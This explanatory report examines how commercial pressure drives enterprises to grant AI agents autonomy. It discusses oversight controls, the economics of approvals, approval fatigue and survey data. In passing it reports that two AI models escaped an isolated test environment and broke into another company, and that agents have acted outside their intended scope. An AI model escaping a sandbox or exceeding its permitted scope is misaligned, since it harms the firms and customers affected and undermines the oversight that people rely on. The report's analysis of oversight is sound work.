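# Commercial pressure and how fast enterprises grant autonomy to AI agents

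## What agent autonomy is and what it costs to supervise

An AI agent uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to take actions in other software. When a customer complains about a late parcel, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent can look up the order, issue a refund and close the complaint. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), companies now connect agents to systems including customer-record platforms, databases, ticketing systems, code repositories and financial software.

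After receiving a goal, an agent works in a loop. Its language model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Errors can therefore build on each other. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-technology company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the damage with further actions based on it.

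Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve, review or intervene. People choose this level separately from what the agent is able to do. A firm can limit a very capable agent to writing drafts, or give a poor one unrestricted access to a customer database. Firms make this choice under pressure from staff who want fewer interruptions, vendors who want larger deployments, and investors who want a return on the money already spent.

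### A ladder with four steps

Four steps cover most of the arrangements that firms use. A refund agent serves as the example.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person does | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Drafts or recommends | Carries out the action | Proposes a $40 refund, which a clerk then issues |
| Act after approval | Prepares the action and waits | Accepts or refuses it | Fills in the refund, which a clerk releases |
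| Act and report | Acts, then tells someone | Reads the report and reverses errors where possible | Pays the refund and lists it in the day's log |
| Act alone within limits | Acts inside fixed bounds and stops at the edge | Sets the bounds, watches alarms and samples | Pays anything under $100 and passes larger claims to a clerk |

The move from "act after approval" to "act and report" changes the most, because the person learns of the action only after it has happened. That may not matter much for a refund, since the firm can often get the money back, but it matters a great deal for a deleted file or an email to every customer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control" when an agent has already taken an irreversible step before it asks.

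Products seldom give an agent the same level of autonomy for every action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers a simple confirmation and also a "return of control", in which the person can change the details of an action before it runs. Knowing that a company "runs autonomous agents" is therefore of little use without knowing which actions the agents may take alone.

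### Controls and the people who set them

A control is any measure that limits or checks an agent. The most visible is the approval prompt, a request that a person accept or refuse one proposed action before it runs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes several ways to start a review. Developers can list actions that always require one, the agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, and the program that coordinates several agents can request human review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. Each method misses some problems. An agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain will not flag errors it makes confidently, and a fixed list covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

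Other controls work without a person at each step. Restricted permissions keep an agent away from data and tools that its task does not need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because ordinary access security only decides whether a user may reach a resource. It relies on employment, training and law to govern what the user then does, and those constraints do not cover an agent with legitimate access. The book proposes checking every action as the agent attempts it, then allowing it, sending it for review or denying it. These checks would be combined with credentials tied to one task and a limit on spending.

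Isolation keeps an agent in a test copy, away from the live (production) system that customers or staff depend on. Isolation can fail. In July 2026, according to TechTarget, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Logging records what happened but does not prevent anything by itself. Rollback restores an earlier state, which works for a database with a good backup but not for a message that a customer has already read. Shutdown stops the agent if someone notices the problem in time.

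At least four groups in a firm have a say in agent autonomy and its supervision, and their interests differ. They include the business unit that wants the work done, the engineers and the security department. The business unit owns the budget and feels every delay. The engineers build the permissions, tests and backups, and are usually best placed to know how the agent fails. The security department decides on access. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that chief information security officers are revising basic security practice to stop agents with excessive privileges from doing harm. The difficulty is doing this while keeping the agents useful.

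The legal department has to ask who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the American law of agency, which holds a principal liable for an agent's wrongful conduct within the authority that the principal gave or later ratified. The principal can also be liable for how it selects, trains and oversees the agent. The paper suggests that lawmakers could set a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a firm's decision to remove an approval step could become evidence in court.

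Someone outside these four groups does much of the daily supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person supervising an agent is commonly the person using it to get a task done. That user has to judge whether each step is safe while also wanting the task finished.

### What GitHub gained from its agents

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, rewrote the runtime of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in 2026, and the figures from that project show the appeal of autonomy. The runtime is the program that runs the agent's sessions, tools and calls to the language model, and GitHub moved it from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the company's own account. Toub, the Microsoft engineer who drove most of the work, presents it as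 a rewrite that nobody could have afforded before agents.

Coding agents wrote most of the new program, which has more than 800,000 lines, in about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the work took around $120,000 in tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By comparison, five engineers working 2,000 hours each at $90 an hour would cost $900,000. The team size and rate are assumptions, but the team would still cost more even if both were considerably too high.

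GitHub has an interest in the story because it did the work with a product it sells. The year-or-two figure is one engineer's estimate for a project that never took place. The "one engineer" in GitHub's publicity had teammates who built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). The quoted bill leaves out their hours.

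*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes how Toub divided the job among agent sessions, each with its own branch, a separate copy of the code where changes affect nobody else. One component alone took 15 sessions. The results reached the main code through 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. GitHub ran its existing end-to-end tests against the replacement code throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also lists automated testing and human review among the methods, and adds that GitHub kept shipping releases during the work. In the ladder's terms, the agents acted alone inside their branches and acted after approval when changing the main code.

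That is about one approval for every 6,000 lines, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000. Assuming a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and costs $90 an hour, reading them all would have taken 2,000 hours and cost $180,000, 50% more than the tokens. A large part of GitHub's gain therefore came from using tests in place of human review.

Tests could be relied on this heavily because the new program had to do the same things as the old one, which served as a specification. Even so, Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, met this problem when it moved the service through which customers reach Claude from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), but checking the code was harder than producing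 it, because customers of a live system rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic had to build a way to compare the new service with the old one before it could trust the result.

Review also serves a purpose. Microsoft reported that 67.9% of an agent's pull requests to its .NET software succeeded, so about a third did not. The rate for its staff was 87.1%, but the agent and the staff worked on different mixes of tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of relative skill.

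### When an approval pays for itself

Every control has an oversight cost: the staff time, delay and engineering that it takes up. A short calculation shows when a firm that looks only to its own accounts will bear that cost. The numbers are illustrative, and no company reported them. Approving an action pays for the firm when

A firm can expect to save money by reviewing an agent's action if the review costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent for the firm. That expected loss is the chance that the action is harmful, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches the error, the size of the loss, and the share of the loss that the firm bears.

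Suppose a reviewer whose time costs $90 an hour spends 20 seconds on each action, so each review costs $0.50. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes a $50,000 loss, which makes the expected loss $5 per action. An alert reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions saves $2.50 per action, five times the cost of the review. A tired reviewer who catches a tenth saves $0.50 and only breaks even. Their false-negative rates, the shares of harmful actions they let through, are 50% and 90%. If the firm bears only 30% of the loss, the tired reviewer saves it $0.15 per action, which is less than the review costs, so the firm drops the review.

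| Errors caught | Firm's share of the loss | Saving to the firm | Saving to everyone | What the firm does at $0.50 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $2.50 | $2.50 | Keeps the check |
| 50% | 30% | $0.75 | $2.50 | Keeps the check |
| 30% | 30% | $0.45 | $1.50 | Drops the check |
| 10% | 100% | $0.50 | $0.50 | Breaks even |
| 10% | 30% | $0.15 | $0.50 | Drops the check |

The middle row is the worrying one. A reviewer who catches three errors in ten prevents $1.50 of expected damage for $0.50 of work, which is worthwhile for society. But the firm bears only 30% of the damage, so it saves only $0.45 and ends the review. The other 70% is external loss, which falls on customers or others instead of the firm that deployed the agent.

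Economists have built fuller versions of this argument. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models breaches of AI systems and multiplies the firm's own loss by (1 + *e*), where *e* measures the damage to outsiders. If a firm bears 30% of the total loss, *e* is about 2.3. When *e* is above zero, the firm may deploy more AI than is best for society. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a firm's spending on checks falls toward the minimum feasible level as its liability for unchecked failures approaches zero. Both results come from models, and the 30% used here is a guess. Lawsuits, contracts and departing customers all raise a real firm's share of the loss, by amounts that probably vary a lot between industries.

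The catch rate is just as uncertain, and it depends on how many prompts the firm sends. At 1,000 prompts a day, a reviewer spends five and a half hours answering them and sees one harmful action every ten working days. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that users who face a stream of prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is known as approval fatigue, and Anthropic has measured it in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users also tend to accept a machine's proposal even when it is wrong. Experienced developers take an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their paper argues for a position and draws on studies of many kinds of automation, so it is better evidence that more prompts lower the catch rate than of what the rate is.

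Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect. An automated guard scored 125 coding actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews and then grew steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people, and one author labelled all 125 actions. The simulation shows that more approval prompts can make a system less safe, but studies of actual reviewers are needed to show how often that happens in offices.

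The illustrative model supports the same conclusion. A tired reviewer who sees 1,000 actions and catches a tenth of the errors stops as many as an alert one who sees 200 actions, picked at random, and catches half. Reviewing 200 actions costs $100 a day instead of $500, and it catches more errors if the firm picks the riskiest 200. A firm can therefore cut prompts out of a sincere concern for safety, but a firm in a hurry would also want fewer prompts, so the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. One sign is whether the firm measures what its reviewers catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* asks for evaluations of oversight to cover detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental load involved, and the outcome of recovery. A firm could begin by planting harmless test errors among the prompts and counting how many its reviewers stop.

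A firm can also reduce the loss a harmful action can cause. Spending caps and tested backups do this, so they justify more autonomy in a way that confidence in the agent does not. At the harm rate above, if the reviewer is alert and the firm bears the full loss, a 20-second check is worth its cost only when a harmful action could cost more than $10,000. If the refund agent can never pay out more than $100, and cannot split a large claim into many small ones, nobody needs to approve its refunds one at a time.

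The model leaves out the loss when reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions. It also treats each action as separate, although one wrong step can lead to ten more, which makes an early check worth more than the formula implies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes this spread of errors in its own formula for how much to delegate, along with the harm from an unreviewed action and the cost of a review. An exercise in the book has students estimate these quantities from one week of an agent's logs, which is a reasonable start for review costs but too short a period to estimate rare harm well.

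### Delay and rivals

Waiting for an approval often costs more than the staff time spent on it. Suppose each prompt waits ten minutes for an answer and the delay costs the business $6 an hour. The wait adds $1.00, bringing the total cost of an approval to $1.50. At that cost, the alert reviewer still saves the firm money if it bears the whole loss ($2.50), but no longer does if it bears only 30% ($0.75). *Agent-Native Applications* argues more generally that too much oversight cancels the efficiency that was the reason for delegating, and that time pressure makes reviews worse.

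If managers believe that 10,000 approvals will delay a product by a week, and that a rival will take $20,000 of business in that week, each approval costs another $2.00. That brings the total to $3.50, and even an alert reviewer in a firm that bears the full loss fails the test. This estimate is the hardest part of the calculation to verify, because nobody can audit the sales that a rival would have won, and it tends to come from the people who want to move faster.

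*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more formal model of a different race, the one between developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks). In the model, waiting has so little value that the risk of a catastrophe hitting both developers does not slow them. They do slow down if whoever deploys an unsafe system faces a private penalty, because a larger penalty means a system must be worth more before its developer deploys it. The penalty has to be tied to something observable beforehand, such as deployment without independent safety certification. The analogy to ordinary companies with refund agents is loose, since they face nothing so extreme, but it suggests why industry-wide worry about agents may not change any firm's pace, while a cost that one firm had to pay itself would change that firm's pace.

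### Five questions for an evidence bar

Several organisations have proposed staged-autonomy frameworks, which sort agents into levels and set conditions for moving up. Each condition is a promotion gate, and the amount and kind of evidence a framework requires is its evidence bar. A framework can stop a firm from granting more autonomy until it has that evidence, or it can merely make a decision the firm has already taken look respectable. Five questions help to tell which a framework does.

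1. Is there a numerical threshold? The harm rate and the catch rate are numbers, and a gate that asks for "consistent reliability" lets a firm pass by declaring that it has passed.

2. Is the sample large enough? An agent that does harm once in 10,000 actions will usually look perfect over a few hundred.

3. Does someone independent check it? The business unit that pays for the delay should not be the only judge of whether the delay is still necessary. The checker might be an internal audit team or an outside assessor, as long as neither gains from a pass.

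4. Does it rise with the possible loss? If the loss from one bad action grows tenfold, the harm rate has to fall to a tenth to leave the expected loss where it was. A single bar for $100 refunds and $50,000 transfers is too strict for one or too lax for the other.

5. Does failure take autonomy away? Vendors replace the underlying model, engineers connect new tools, and a result from the spring may describe an agent that no longer exists by autumn. A framework that only ever promotes will, given enough time, put every agent on the top step.

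## What enterprise surveys say about delegated authority

Firms rarely publish what their agents may do without approval, so most figures come from surveys of managers, and they seem to conflict. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), published by the trade site Help Net Security on 9 October, reported that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. On 22 October the same site reported that 70% of organisations had let AI take over work that had needed a person's approval a year earlier.

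The 70% comes from a survey by Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems on a network can reach each other. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) and *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered it. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a larger survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) described one that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for Cequence Security. Fortune (2025) covered a survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. The remaining results in the table come from the surveyors' own publications: HFS Research's *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) and an article by Deloitte. Few of these accounts print the question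 respondents answered, so the table gives the closest published wording.

| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Workato (automation software) and Amazon Web Services | Trust agents with only limited or routine operational tasks | 43% |
| Dynatrace, November to December 2025 | 919 leaders responsible for agent projects | Dynatrace (monitoring software) | Agents' decisions that a human verifies | 69% |
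| Deloitte, published January 2026 | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | Deloitte (consulting) | Have a mature governance model for agents | 21% |
| HFS Research, 2026 | 545 senior executives at Fortune 2000 firms | Partnership with Genpact (outsourcing and AI services) | Highest level of autonomy they are comfortable operating | 78% supervised or lower, 22% higher |
| EMA, published August 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security (security software) | Agents have acted outside their intended scope | 65% |
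| Illumio, published October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | Illumio (network security) | AI makes decisions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Illumio, same survey | The same | The same | Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Vanson Bourne, published November 2026 | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | Not named; the article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy | Their team's AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes with no approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI |

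### Three versions of Illumio's 70%

According to Zorz, 70% of respondents let AI both decide and act in cases where a person had to approve a year earlier. Lagonsin mentions only that they delegate decisions, not actions. Help Net Security's one-line summary of Zorz's article is stronger than either account, saying that 70% of organisations let "agents act without human sign-off". Neither article quotes the survey question, so it is unclear which version is closest to what the 1,100 respondents answered.

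The three versions differ in what they count. Suppose a bank's AI now sorts security alerts that an analyst sorted last year. The bank has delegated a decision that needed a person, so it belongs in Lagonsin's 70%, but few people would describe this as letting agents act without sign-off. All three versions also compare this year with last year, so the 70% measures change rather than how much autonomy agents have. A firm that has moved one trivial decision to AI counts the same as one that has dropped every approval, and a firm that dropped every approval two years ago might truthfully answer no.

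Illumio's more specific questions produced much lower figures. According to Lagonsin, 32% of respondents are comfortable letting AI run security investigations without human review, 29% with unsupervised code deployments, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions. These figures measure comfort rather than practice. Lagonsin's closest measure of practice covers only the 56% of respondents who accept more cyber risk than they did a year ago. Of that group, 47%, or 26% of the whole sample, permit autonomous AI actions in production systems. The article gives no figure for the other 44% of respondents, so the overall share could be anywhere from 26% to 70%. It is probably below 47%, since firms with less appetite for risk are unlikely to permit such actions at a higher rate.

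The audit figure shows the same sensitivity to wording more clearly, because the same people answered both questions. Zorz reports that 84% claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio's count of security problems requires similar care in reading. Three-quarters of organisations had a security issue or a "warning sign" in the past year, but 35% of respondents reported a recommendation that would have created a risk if somebody had followed it. An agent making such a recommendation is at the "suggest" step on the ladder of autonomy.

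One company could give most of the answers in the table without contradicting itself. For example, a retailer might have let an agent label support tickets since the spring, while still having a clerk release every refund and keeping agents away from its payment system. Its head of IT could tell Illumio that AI now makes decisions that needed approval last year, and tell Harvard Business Review's researchers that the firm trusts agents only with routine tasks. They could also hesitate to let AI make an operational decision alone, choose "supervised autonomy" for HFS, and tell Deloitte that the firm's governance is immature.

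### Comfort, permission and practice

HFS asked executives at large firms how much autonomy they were comfortable giving AI agents. Of those surveyed, 14% were comfortable with no autonomy, 34% with assisted execution, 29% with supervised autonomy, 12% with autonomy inside one domain and 10% with broad autonomy. The executive summary presents these answers as current practice, saying that nearly 80% of enterprises "still operate these systems in assisted or supervised modes". Only 63% chose assisted or supervised, and HFS reaches the higher figure by including the executives who were comfortable with no autonomy. Of the 22% who would accept more autonomy, over half would limit an agent to one domain.

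HFS also asked the same executives for the most advanced kind of agent their organisation had deployed or was developing. Thirty-four percent chose one of three kinds that complete work across several steps or departments with little or no human involvement, compared with the 22% who are comfortable with high autonomy. Some firms therefore seem to be building agents with more freedom than their own executives want to grant, although the categories do not match exactly and "developing" may mean a prototype.

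Two surveys of security operations produced different figures for action without human approval. *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Kai, in which 32% of organisations allowed automated remediation (fixing a weakness or stopping an attack) without human approval. When Darktrace, another security company, asked professionals to choose the level of AI autonomy in their security operations centre, 14% said AI can act independently and 70% said it acts with human approval. Kai's figure counts any organisation that permits at least some automatic fixes, while Darktrace's respondents described the whole operation. "Automated" can also include a simple script that blocks a suspicious address without using a language model.

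Dynatrace's 69% is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its report gives the number as the share of agents' decisions that humans verify, but the accompanying text refers to "more than two-thirds of respondents". These shares can differ widely. If one of two firms verifies every decision and the other verifies none, half of the firms verify decisions, but the share of decisions verified could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on which firm's agents make more decisions. The text also counts data-quality checks and logs among the ways humans validate decisions. When Dynatrace asked directly about validation methods, 47% named human review of outputs.

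Dynatrace's summary, *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, describes a second figure differently from the full report. In the full report, 13% of respondents are building only autonomous agents, 23% only supervised ones and 64% both. The summary says the 13% "rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents", which suggests that the agents are finished and the firms depend on them. The 64% figure is more useful, since firms set autonomy separately for each action.

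### Who answers and who pays

People at different levels of a firm describe its agents differently. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives believed their AI had high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI systems, surveyed 260 engineers, architects and senior leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026) reports that 58% of the leaders said their organisation had documented, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready for deployment, compared with 46% of the people who build the agents.

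None of Dynatrace's 919 respondents ticked "we do not have formal criteria" for moving an agent from pilot to production. That option came at the end of a list of respectable criteria such as security, accuracy and human oversight, and the respondents were responsible for the projects. Anyone who considers accuracy before a launch could tick "accuracy". The zero is therefore better evidence about the question than about the gates firms use, and it is far from showing that firms set the numerical threshold an evidence bar needs.

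Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured. Illumio found that firms put too little weight on restricting what agents can reach. Dynatrace concluded that firms need better monitoring, and HFS and Genpact concluded that they need to redesign their processes. A sponsor whose business grows with autonomy can ask a question that favors it. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that Caylent, a cloud services company, found 98% of leaders willing to let agents change production systems with the right safeguards. A security vendor can emphasize risk instead. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Trellix survey of 600 security chiefs in which 95% of companies showed insider risk from agents. Sponsors have more influence over which questions a survey asks and which answer becomes the headline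 than over the numbers themselves, and none of this means that anyone invented the numbers.

EMA's 65% may be less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every enterprise where agents have acted outside their intended scope at least once. If a firm runs ten agents and each has a 10% chance of exceeding its scope, the chance of at least one incident is 65%. With 50 agents, a 2% chance for each gives almost the same result. Mascellino notes that many of the surveyed organisations run dozens of agents, so the 65% is compatible with agents that rarely exceed their scope. The 29% who reported measurable organisational impact are more worrying, though Mascellino does not say how large the impact was.

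Firms can also report only the incidents they notice. Sinch, a communications company, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers and found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that the rate was 81% among organisations with the most mature governance. Mature governance probably does not cause failures, since those firms may run more agents, or may be better at spotting a bad one and readier to switch it off. A high incident count is therefore a poor guide to how careless a firm has been.

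Many of EMA's respondents were confident about controls they did not have. According to Mascellino, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to the least access the task requires. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted. With 202 respondents, the margin of error is six or seven points, much smaller than the gap between 94% and 33%.

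### Surveys that measured change

A single survey cannot show whether firms are loosening or tightening control. Three publishers have compared results over time, and their findings differ. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) reports that product chiefs became much more willing to grant autonomy during the autumn of 2025. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), which uses surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat, reports that firms pulled back in the summer of 2026. *Agentic AI is here* (2026), from Box, which sells software for storing and managing company documents, reports rapid growth in governance.

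| Survey | Measure | Earlier | Later | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Product chiefs who refuse agents meaningful autonomy | 98.3% (August 2025) | 63.3% (November 2025) | Apparently the mix of industries |
| VentureBeat | Firms that allow unreviewed production changes or are building towards them | 75% (July 2026) | 56% (August 2026) | Separate volunteers, with more purchasing decision-makers |
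| VentureBeat | Firms that expect to keep human review | 20% (July 2026) | 42% (August 2026) | The same |
| Box | Organisations with established or advanced governance frameworks | 24% (2025) | 73% (2026) | Countries, company sizes and job roles |

PYMNTS surveyed 60 chief product officers at American firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. Resistance fell from 98.3% in August, which fits 59 out of 60 people, to 63.3% in November, which is 38 people, a drop of about 21. Chance alone would not produce a fall of 35 points, even with a margin of 12 points on the November figure. A change in who answered might account for part of it, and the percentages suggest that there was one. PYMNTS gives the November shares of firms piloting or using agents as 19.4% in goods, 25% in services and 30.8% in technology. These match 6 firms out of 31, 4 out of 16 and 4 out of 13, which add up to 60. The August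 share for services was 4.3%, which matches 1 out of 23. If August also had 60 respondents, the November sample had seven fewer services firms, and what PYMNTS calls a fivefold explosion in services was a rise from one firm to four.

PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Lab and Into the Org Chart* (2026) also shifts in what it means by "autonomy". It opens by referring to "meaningful autonomy" but later describes the same people as willing to grant agents "access to directories". An agent can read a directory and still need approval for everything it does. The report explains the change as a recalibration "where the cost of inaction increasingly outweighs concerns about control". This would be direct evidence of commercial pressure if survey responses supported it, but the report cites no question about the cost of inaction.

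Product chiefs are also the executives most likely to be affected by a delay. In December 2025, a month after the PYMNTS survey, the access-management company Apono commissioned a survey of 250 senior security professionals. Most said their organisations were slowing agent projects (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*). Both surveys may be accurate for the people they questioned.

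VentureBeat's results deserve more attention because it asked specifically about letting agents' changes go into production based on automated tests, with no human review. In August it had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen respondents is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.56 and *n* = 118, the margin is 0.09, so the 56% could easily be 47% or 65%.

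Plumb does not give the number of respondents in July. If it was similar, the margin of error on the difference between the two months is about 12 points, and a fall of 19 points is too large to be chance. But July's figure may have been unusually high. In VentureBeat's June survey, reported by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds of firms allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. A fall from two-thirds to 56% is 11 points, which is within the margin.

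These calculations assume a random sample, but VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, which can add a separate error. If half of all firms allowed unreviewed changes, and people at those firms were one and a half times as likely to respond, the survey would report 60%, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Plumb acknowledges the self-selection, and also that 53% of August's respondents were final purchasing decision-makers, compared with 44% in July. Among final decision-makers at firms with agents, the share fell from 88% to 61%, so this difference between the samples does not explain the decline.

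Another result in the same survey suggests that the samples differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Large companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so a change in which firms VentureBeat reached seems a more likely explanation than growing adoption, which is Plumb's interpretation. That change could also explain some of the apparent retreat from autonomy.

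VentureBeat's headline figure of 56% also combines current practice with plans. Among respondents with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed production changes without review for specific agents or changes they considered low-risk, and 24% were building towards this within a year. The 32% is the better estimate of current practice and covers only low-risk cases, so the 56% does not conflict with HFS's finding that 10% of executives are comfortable with broad autonomy.

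### Tests that agents passed before they failed

VentureBeat also asked about the tests that would replace human review. Among organisations that run evaluations before deployment, 61% had seen at least one AI agent or feature built on a language model pass internal testing and then cause a customer-facing failure in the previous 12 months. This matters for any framework that gives agents more autonomy based on test results, because a firm's own tests are the evidence it can most easily produce.

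The 61% has the same weakness as EMA's 65%, since a firm with many releases has many chances to be counted. It doesn't measure the share of approved agents that later failed, which a promotion gate would need. It also mixes agents with simpler features, such as a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. Still, two earlier waves had roughly similar results. The share was half of firms in June, according to Machine Learning Times, and just under half in July, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. That summary also reports that the share of firms that fully trust automated evaluation nearly tripled between those two months, while the failure rate did not change. Either trust grew without better results, or the July respondents were a more trusting group.

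Firms do not always enforce the tests they have. Harness, which sells software release tools, found that 74% of organisations were confident their testing would catch a failure serious enough to affect production, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocks every bad release. At the other firms, someone can decide to ship after a failed test, and a deadline would have the most influence at that point.

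### What firms mean by governance

General survey questions about governance can produce very different results from specific ones. In Box's 2026 survey, 73% of respondents had established or advanced governance frameworks, but only 34% had formal standards for how agents access company data. Even if every firm with such standards also has a framework, more than half of the firms with frameworks lack these standards, which should be among the first things a framework covers.

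The rise from 24% to 73% is less reliable than it looks because the 2025 and 2026 surveys sampled different groups. The Harris Poll surveyed 1,640 IT professionals for Box between 30 April and 8 May 2026, in four countries and at companies with at least 100 employees. The 2025 survey covered more countries, companies of varying sizes and a different set of roles. Box calls comparisons with 2025 "directional at best". Between the two surveys, the share of organisations that described themselves as advanced or leading-edge in AI also rose from 8% to 64%. A change that large probably reflects the different sample, or a looser definition of "advanced", as well as real progress.

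Deloitte's 21% with mature governance and Box's 73% with frameworks are compatible because the two surveys use different standards. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear boundaries between decisions an agent can make alone and those that need approval, real-time monitoring, and records of the full chain of an agent's actions. A written policy would count as a framework in Box's survey but would not meet Deloitte's description. SecurityBrief Asia's *Survey finds AI agents pose rising security risks for firms* reports that 44% of organisations in a survey by SailPoint, a security company, had policies to secure their agents, while 82% already used agents. Deloitte's figure is the most relevant to delegated authority, because a firm that has not decided which actions need approval has left that decision to whoever sets up the agent.

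Progress in adopting agents does not seem to have brought much confidence either. *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports a Deloitte survey, conducted between April and June 2026, of 501 American leaders whose organisations were at least piloting agents. About 70% did not feel they could trust and govern agents, yet 61% expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with human oversight.

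### A check from university researchers

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on the vendors' surveys. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and on 306 responses to an online questionnaire, concentrating on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. The respondents were engineers and other practitioners who build agents, and they answered questions about how specific systems work, which removes some of the vagueness of asking an executive about a whole company.

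Most of the agents had limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent carries out at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows in which people set the sequence of tasks beforehand. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks before any change reached production. Some teams gave agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a fault but an engineer had to fix it.

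Pan and colleagues attribute these limits mainly to reliability. Teams could not count on an agent to plan consistently over a long task, so they kept tasks short. When practitioners ranked their priorities in development, 38% put core technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. On this evidence, the agents' shortcomings did more than formal policy to keep autonomy low in 2025. If so, teams would relax the limits as models improve, whether or not anyone had strengthened the controls. The researchers, however, think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

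The study has limits as a measure of authority. The number of steps an agent takes does not measure risk, since an agent can delete a database in one step or take 50 steps to read 50 documents. "Human intervention" may be an engineer approving a change or an employee reading an answer. The finding that 74% of systems rely on human evaluation comes from 31 respondents, so it represents about 23 systems. The team recruited respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks. The team included staff of IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and its funding included gifts from Amazon, Google and other companies that sell AI products. Pan and colleagues warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

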